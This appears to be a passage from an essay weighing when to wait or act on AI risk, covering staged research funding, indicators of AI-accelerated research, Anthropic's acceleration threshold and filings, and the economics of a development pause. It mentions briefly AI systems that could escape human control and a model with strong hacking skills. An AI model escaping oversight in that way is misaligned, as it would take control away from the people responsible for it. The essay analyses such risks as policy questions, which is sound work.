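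Suppose a full research programme costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of producing something worth $80 million. Its expected value is $8 million, so a funder who must commit to the whole programme at the start should refuse. But if a $500,000 trial would show whether the method works, the funder could run the trial first and continue only if it succeeds. The expected gain is 10% × (80 − 10) − 0.5, or $6.5 million. If the trial had only a 50% chance of detecting a method that works, the expected gain would still be $3 million.

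Ten independent trials of this kind would cost $5 million and, if reliable, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one method that works. The hits-based funders described earlier accept that most of their grants will fail, and funding in stages reduces how much they spend on the failures.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* concludes that whether a firm facing uncertainty should wait or experiment depends on how much a pilot costs and how much the firm would learn from it. This is a problem for some AI safety research, where a pilot may not produce much useful evidence. A small trial of provably safe designs might work on a toy system and reveal little about a large one, or fail only because it was small. A funder who took that failure as conclusive would drop a good idea. Trials seem best suited to topics with an obvious first experiment, which already score well on tractability.

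### How much warning is there?

The ministry's plan to study first also depends on somebody noticing the speed-up early enough. Fisher and Hanemann suggested using small changes near the bottom of a lake's food chain, such as algae growth, as leading indicators for the fish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three indicators for AI: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents' actions, and how companies divide up their computing power. The company has published its own figures, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

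Recent experience suggests that the warning can be short. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In late September, the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and by early November the estimate had risen to about 1.9. Part of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the data. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

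So a government may get less warning than the company does. METR saw forecasts of future models' scores but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. A ministry that relies on public evidence should therefore assume a lower q than one whose inspectors can see internal results.

Measurement may also be getting harder as it becomes more important. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its own safety case, that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. Even very good measurements would give almost no warning of such a change.

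OpenAI had similarly little time with Astra. Only weeks passed between its first warning about the model's hacking skills and firm evidence of them. That was enough time for one company to add monitoring, but it would not have been enough to pass a law.

### Anthropic's threshold

An organisation can respond faster if it decides in advance what it will do when a measurement crosses a threshold, because it spends less time arguing. Deciding in advance also makes bad news harder to explain away, provided that the threshold is clear and the promised response is significant.

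Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress tests this idea. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI assistant, explains that under the company's safety policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress for the threshold to be met, and the trend must seem likely to lead to more acceleration.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the November filing mentioned earlier, relies on the "expect" part of the rule. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic says it doesn't think this model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Both statements can be true because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

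Expectations matter because much of the evidence comes late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. The October version warned that Anthropic might not identify an acceleration until after it had occurred, and on November 2 the company added that this had already happened.

The size of the delay is uncertain. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. If the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15, which METR thought plausible, the announcement came almost four months late. But most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, wrote on November 6 that it looked as if the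 company had already crossed the threshold.

Acting on expectations means accepting more false alarms. If the ministry prepares as soon as its forecast reaches 30%, it will waste the 20 seven times in ten, an average loss of 14, and avert a loss of 500 three times in ten, an average saving of 150. Early action is worthwhile when precautions cost little compared with the harm. Anthropic's plans for this stage look fairly cheap for a company of its size. They include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, doing security research, and testing its models' motives.

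Outsiders cannot judge the forecast, though. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the acceleration. It is also unclear how much the decision will change. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications, and its policy separates its own plans from stricter industry-wide recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy framework about the speed of research itself. Crossing a threshold has little value as information until the threshold changes what somebody does.

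### Slowing AI down

The argument over slowing AI is partly about keeping a choice open. People who favour a slowdown compare powerful AI to the polluted lake. If developers wait and the danger turns out to be small, they can build the system later, but if they build a system that escapes human control, that may be impossible to undo.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues against waiting for clearer evidence before pausing. It proposes conservative limits now because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. It would also stop developers before they train AI that can do much of AI research, because such systems could find more efficient algorithms that offset limits on hardware. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, this would make the period before such systems are trained critical, which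 is the case where q is too low for studying first.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If AI helps find a cure a year later than it could have, people who die of the disease that year can't benefit from it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The decision to wait therefore depends on the size of the losses on each side, not just on whether they are irreversible. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that reversibility comes in degrees, and that delay can gradually reduce the benefits or eliminate the opportunity altogether.

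Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation of AI is worth 100 if people can control it and does 1,000 of damage if they can't, and that there is a 5% chance they can't. Building it now is worth 45 on average (95 − 50). Pausing for a year reduces the benefit of a controllable system from 100 to 90. If safety research during that year shows whether people can control the system, they build it only if they can, which is worth 85.5 on average (95% of 90). If the research doesn't settle the question and they build it anyway, the average is 35.5 (85.5 − 50). The pause is therefore worthwhile if the research has more than a 19% chance of settling the question.

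A pause only delays the risk unless people learn something during it. If the risk is 1% instead of 5%, the research needs a 99% chance of success to justify the pause. Two people could accept the argument for keeping options open and still disagree about a pause, because one thinks the risk is lower or expects less from a year of safety research.

Rivals also weaken the case for a pause. If there is an even chance that someone else will build the same uncontrollable system during the pause, the research needs a 38% chance of success, instead of 19%, to justify pausing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives competition as one reason he considers a complete stop undesirable as well as infeasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely.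 He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants developers to slow down enough to steer, with legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI.

Amodei has an obvious interest in continuing to build AI, and his company seems unwilling to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will pace its work only if the whole industry does. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company similarly suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. The calculation about rivals supports this position, but every company can use it as an excuse.

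States may have selfish reasons to agree to a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence. Both would bear the cost of losing control, which can exceed the value of winning safely. A country that puts enough weight on that cost would want to pause for its own sake, even if winning would bring a large military advantage. The paper's conclusions depend on how governments judge that cost, the point on which experts disagree most.

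Large benefits from AI don't automatically favour speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that the amount a society should pay to remove a risk of extinction rises with the growth AI would bring, because people then have more to lose. But some opposition to AI may have little to do with catastrophe. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), sufficiently cautious households veto AI development even when its total benefits exceed its costs, because they can't buy shares in the companies that would profit. If they could, they would not veto it, provided a veto had at least a small cost. For that opposition, wider ownership might be a better remedy than delay.

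A partial slowdown also gains less time than its size suggests. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), growth in total resources makes up for much of a cut in the share that goes to research. If total resources triple every year and progress is proportional to research resources, halving the share delays a milestone that was a year away by less than six months. The delay stays under eight months however distant the milestone is.

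Governments that don't want a slowdown now could still pay to make one possible later, for example by agreeing on inspections and on ways to track large computing centres. This would cost much less than a pause, but the money would be wasted if nobody ever needed one. If negotiating inspections takes two years and a warning comes only one year before a slowdown is needed, governments have to start negotiating before the warning.
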